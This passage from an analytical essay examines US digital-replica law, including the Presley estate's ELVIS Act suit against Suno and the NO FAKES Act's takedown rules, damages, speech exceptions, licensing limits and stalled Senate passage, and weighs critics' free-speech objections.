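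The owners of Elvis Presley's rights sued Suno in California on 6 November 2026, this time directly under the ELVIS Act. They submitted almost 50 recordings that they say contain a voice "readily identifiable" as Presley's (So, 2026, *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act*). Suno told Henderson that it screens uploaded audio and does not allow prompts for specific artists (Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*).

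If the recordings sound as the plaintiffs say, they will be better evidence than a country twang. The plaintiffs would still struggle to show that Suno's primary purpose is to produce Presley's voice, since it makes songs of every kind. The publishing rule looks more promising, but a court would have to decide whether Suno or its user made the voice public, and what Suno knew. Other AI companies would learn far more from a ruling on those questions than they did from the Cash case.

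### Other states

Several states have passed laws since Tennessee, though not always in the same way. Illinois extended its right of publicity to unauthorised digital replicas in 2024. California passed two narrower laws that September. One makes certain vaguely worded contract terms on digital replicas unenforceable if the performer had no lawyer or union, and the other requires consent from the estates of dead performers. Rothman expected the spread of state laws to strengthen the case for a federal law that overrides them.

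## What would the NO FAKES Act do, and is McTier right that it supports free speech?

The NO FAKES Act would be that federal law, although it would leave many of the existing state laws in place. It would give people the right over digital replicas and a way to make platforms remove unauthorised ones. McTier says it does this "while also supporting free speech rights". Her claim is mostly true of the rules a court would apply, but much less true of the removal procedure, and many disputes would probably end there.

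### Four versions in three years

Coons, Blackburn and two other senators published a discussion draft in October 2023. The Campaign replied with an unsigned statement thanking the senators for "draft legislation" and saying it looked forward to working with others to "strengthen this proposal". Cantrell (2023) reported the statement in *Music Industry Organizations Back Newly Proposed 'No Fakes' AI Bill*.

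The sponsors introduced a formal bill in 2024, and by then the Campaign had stopped asking for improvements. In a statement published by the Human Artistry Campaign, McTier called the bill "strong legislation" with "clear protections and exceptions for the public interest and free speech". The American Federation of Musicians and the talent agency CAA, which also supported the bill, were more measured on the same page, both calling it "an important step". On 6 September 2024 an opposing coalition of libraries, civil-liberties groups, start-ups and technology companies wrote to two of the sponsors with "serious concerns". The letter appears in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Outlines Serious Concerns with the NO FAKES Act* (2024).

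A third version, endorsed by the Campaign, followed in April 2025. Under it, the only formal way to answer a takedown notice was to go to court within 14 days, according to Authors Alliance's *NO FAKES 2025* (2025).

Sponsors introduced the fourth version of the bill on 20 May 2026, as S. 4591 in the Senate and H.R. 8915 in the House, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). This version adds a counter-notice procedure, an exemption for libraries and archives, and technical fixes for music streaming. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), a release from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists endorsers including OpenAI, YouTube, TikTok, Disney and the Motion Picture Association. So the film industry, which refused to sign the Campaign's principles in 2023, now backs the Campaign's main bill.

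McTier said in that release that the bill "stands ready for passage", which was slightly early. Graham Davies of DIMA, the streaming services' association, said in the same release there were "still outstanding issues", and within a month the Senate Judiciary Committee had replaced the entire text with an amended version. McTier's view of the bill's effect on speech barely changed between 2024 and 2026, even though the sponsors thought the bill needed a counter-notice "to better protect Americans' free speech rights". The sponsors' concern makes McTier's 2024 assurance look too generous.

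### The right and who could enforce it

The committee's text of the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a digital replica as a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as a particular individual. The replica must either show the person in something they never performed or change a real performance so much that its "fundamental character" is different. The definition excludes human impersonators, so Johnny Cash's estate could not have used the bill against the singer it says Coca-Cola's agency hired. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, says the bill creates a property right in a person's "look, voice, and general style". Including "general style" seems wrong, because the definition does not mention style.

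The right would be a form of property that people could license but not sell during their lifetime. Their heirs would hold it for ten years and could then renew it for five years at a time if there had been some authorised public use of the voice or likeness in the previous two years. Keeping an old record on sale would count. The right would end 70 years after death at the latest. It would also cover people who have already died, so the owners of Elvis Presley's rights could probably hold the new right until August 2047.

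The act would prohibit publishing a replica without permission, but not making one in private. An individual would be liable only if they knew that the replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. A second rule covers tools that are primarily designed or marketed to replicate specific people without permission, or that have little other commercial use. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns in *NO FAKES, Real Censorship* (2026) that if an app animated old photographs, anybody in one of them could get it shut down. That seems unlikely, because the tool would have to target "specifically identified" individuals, and the bill expressly protects general-purpose products.

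The bill would help the Memphis singer, whose voice a stranger cloned, more than Tennessee's law does. She could claim $5,000 from the uploader without proving that she had lost work, and if she won, he would also have to pay her reasonable legal fees. The schoolgirl in the faked racist recording would have the same claim, and her parents could bring it for her, though a teenage defendant may not be able to pay the $5,000.

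### How a takedown would work

The singer would first send a notice to the platform's registered agent. The notice would have to identify her and the track, and state that she believes in good faith that the replica is unauthorised and that none of the bill's exceptions applies. The platform would then have to remove the track "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" and tell both her and the uploader. Sites built around user uploads, such as YouTube, would also have to remove later uploads that match the track's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a specific piece of material. A platform that follows this procedure would not be liable to her.

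The uploader could respond with a counter-notice. He would have to sign it by hand in front of a notary, explain why the removal was a mistake, and swear to this under penalty of perjury. He would also have to agree that a federal court could hear a case against him and give his contact details, which the platform would pass to the singer if it decided to restore the track. The platform could restore the track after at least 14 days, unless the singer sued first, but the bill does not require it to do so.

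If the uploader was anonymous, the singer could ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify him. She would need her original notice and a sworn statement of her purpose, but no judge would review her claim first. This solves a real problem with the Tennessee law, which has no such procedure. Inserra objects that the same subpoena could expose whistleblowers and critics of governments, and he is right that the bill has no test to distinguish them from someone who clones a singer. Requiring a judge's review would slow the singer down, but the delay seems reasonable.

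### What a platform could owe

A video site that ignored the singer's notice and made no good-faith effort to follow the procedure would owe $5,000 for each unauthorised display, copy, transmission or instance of the replica on the site. The total would reach the bill's maximum of $750,000 per work at 150 instances, and would be the same for 10,000. The bill does not specify whether each play of a track is a separate transmission. If a court decided that it was, 150 plays would reach the maximum.

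A site that had made a good-faith effort to comply, but wrongly left the track up, would instead owe $25,000 however many instances there were. If the singer's actual losses and the site's profits from the track came to more than these set amounts, she could claim that total instead, and the $750,000 limit would not apply. A court could also add punitive damages for wilful violations.

Inserra cites a calculation by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, that roughly 1,300 uploads could expose one service to more than $1 billion. The arithmetic is about right, since 1,334 works at the maximum of $750,000 each total just over $1 billion. But this assumes that the service was not trying to comply and owed the maximum for every work. A service that was trying to comply, and mishandled 1,300 works, would owe $32.5 million, which is still enough to make a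 platform cautious about refusing a notice.

### The exceptions for speech

The bill exempts news, public affairs and sports reports that use a relevant replica. It also exempts documentary, historical and biographical portrayals, even somewhat fictional ones, unless they give the false impression that the person really took part. Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses are exempt too. None of these exemptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

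Judging by these exceptions alone, McTier has a decent case because most of them, unlike Tennessee's exemptions, do not depend on what the First Amendment already protects.

Critics object that the list is closed and that some of its wording is narrow. Satire and criticism must be "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest", and Inserra notes that the First Amendment contains neither condition. He expects people who dislike a critical video to argue that it was made in bad faith. His best evidence is from the committee meeting on the bill, where Senator Peter Welch said the bill was needed to stop an AI-made advertisement attacking Representative Becca Balint of Vermont, because the advertisement "was not satire".

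The sponsors reply that they based the exceptions on recognised First Amendment protections, and Coons says they strengthened the bill "without compromising Americans' free speech rights". They have a point, because the Constitution would still protect speech that the exceptions leave out, and the bill lets uploaders raise any valid legal defence in a counter-notice. But if Welch, a co-sponsor, reads the bill as covering a political attack ad, other politicians' lawyers will probably argue the same.

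### Removal before review

The removal procedure is a bigger problem for McTier's claim. In June 2026 EFF and other civil-society groups warned the committee about a "heckler's veto", in which anyone who objects to lawful speech can get it taken down. The consumer group Public Knowledge and the Center for Democracy & Technology also wrote to the committee, in *Letter to Senate Judiciary on NO FAKES Act*. The worry is that platforms will remove videos before checking whether they are lawful, since they lose nothing by removing a lawful video and may have to pay for keeping an unlawful one. Section 230, the federal law that usually shields websites from liability for what their users post, would not protect them, because the bill classes the new right as intellectual property, which Section 230 does not cover.

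Supporters answer that the bill punishes abuse. Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith would count as knowing. In July 2025, a letter on the website of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) pointed out that senders had to consider whether something was a digital replica, but that the definition of a replica included satire and other protected speech. The 2026 text addresses part of this complaint by requiring senders to consider the exceptions too.

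Inserra doubts that penalties will deter false notices, because such notices are common under the similar procedure for copyright. He cites studies in which the share of false or improper notices ranges from 5% to 70%. That range is too wide to support a forecast, and copyright law, unlike this bill, sets no fixed minimum penalty for a false notice, so senders may be more careful under the bill. A parodist would still have to find a lawyer and sue to collect the penalty.

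EFF's most convincing objection is that the bill would penalize platforms for reasonable mistakes about satire. The bill limits a platform to paying actual damages if it had an "objectively reasonable belief" that a clip was not a digital replica. But a satirical deepfake is a digital replica, so the limit would not help a platform that reasonably but wrongly decided that a clip was satire. EFF says such a platform would face penalties of up to $750,000 per work. That overstates the risk for most platforms, since one that was trying to comply would probably owe $25,000, but few would risk even that amount to keep a stranger's satire online.

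The sponsors offer the counter-notice as a remedy for wrongful removals. It is a clear improvement on the 2025 bill, but the uploader must do more than the person complaining, who can sign electronically and needs no notary. The platform also makes the decision, and it still has every reason to be careful. A comedian who posted a video about this week's news would wait at least two weeks to get it back. Extending the reasonable-belief rule to the exceptions would protect free speech more than the counter-notice does, with little harm to people like the Memphis singer.

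The bill requires platforms to look only for fingerprint matches uploaded after a notice, and says they otherwise have no duty to monitor. Some warnings about automatic removal therefore go too far, such as Inserra's claim that platforms would need broad filters to find all current and future content containing a replica. A more realistic problem is that if somebody reposts an identical copy of a fake with a caption explaining that it is fake, the copy would still match the fingerprint.

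### Who controls a licensed voice?

McTier said in May 2026 that "every American deserves a right to their own identity", but a right that people can license may end up under somebody else's control. EFF's *NO FAKES Act One Pager (June 2025)* (2025) criticises the right for letting companies and heirs sue. A new singer has little bargaining power, and a record label could refuse to sign one who doesn't grant it an exclusive licence over their voice. All three major record companies endorsed the bill, and their interests in licensing could easily differ from those of the Campaign's performers.

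The bill does limit such deals. A licence from a living adult could last no more than ten years and would need a written agreement with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A licence involving a child could last no more than five years, would need a court's approval and would end when the child turns 18. The committee tightened these rules by requiring adult performers to sign for themselves, whereas the version introduced in May would have let a representative sign for them. The amended bill would also stop creditors from taking the right in a bankruptcy.

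The bill leaves several gaps. The limits don't apply where a union agreement on digital replicas governs the licence, which is reasonable if the union bargains well. A label could keep using replicas made under a licence after it expired, as long as it followed the original terms, so a song made with a voice clone in year nine could stay on sale indefinitely. The bill also doesn't require the performer to have a lawyer, whereas the No AI FRAUD Act would have required one for some licences without a union agreement. And it creates no liability for conduct covered by contracts signed before it becomes law, so it may not protect performers whose older contracts are broadly worded.

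As in Tennessee, a label with an exclusive recording contract could also sue over a clone of its artist. It normally could not sue if the artist had approved the clone, but it might be able to if the artist had already given it an exclusive licence.

It is still hard to argue that the bill would leave performers worse off, since a ten-year limit is better than none. But a federal right would also be more valuable to labels, and the bill wouldn't stop them from asking performers for it again after ten years.

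### Which state laws would survive

The bill would preempt state-law claims over digital replicas in expressive works, such as songs and films, with large exceptions. It would preserve claims under state laws that existed on 2 January 2025, and under state laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, whenever they were passed. Tennessee's ELVIS Act would therefore survive, as the Campaign wanted.

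Streaming services asked for a single national rule, but the bill would mostly block new state laws and leave existing ones in force. Keeping those laws also weakens the bill's protection for speech, because its exceptions apply only to the federal claim. A film-maker whose documentary was exempt under the NO FAKES Act could still be sued under the ELVIS Act, whose exemptions are less certain.

### Where the bill stands

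The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026, according to Donaldson (2026), and formally reported it to the Senate on 24 June. The RIAA, the recording industry's trade body, noted in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* that the White House's framework for AI legislation recommends a law of this kind, with clear exceptions for parody, satire and news. In the passage the RIAA quotes, the White House also asks Congress to stop people from abusing such a law "to stifle free speech online", which is what the bill's critics worry about.

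On 30 September, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which avoids a formal vote but fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He had supported the bill in the Judiciary Committee, but now said it was not ready and might cover satire from sites like The Onion or the AI-generated images that President Trump shares, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

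The Onion would have a good defence in court, since satire is exempt, but a platform might remove its video long before a court saw it. Blackburn replied that the bill didn't threaten free speech and was a tool against online scams that would be illegal offline. This doesn't really answer Cruz, because the bill also covers replicas that deceive no one, and labelling a video as AI-generated is no defence. Coons argued that the bill had been through hearings and committee votes and was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". His description of the process is fair, but it doesn't address Cruz's objection to the bill's contents.

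Despite Cruz's objection, the Senate's leaders could still schedule a debate and an ordinary vote on the bill. It could also pass as part of a larger package. Blackburn's spokesperson said the senator was negotiating one with the White House that would combine the NO FAKES Act with children's online safety rules and limits on state AI laws, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. Cruz told Trump over the summer that the package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate, Raw Story reported. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will expire and its supporters will need to introduce a fifth version.
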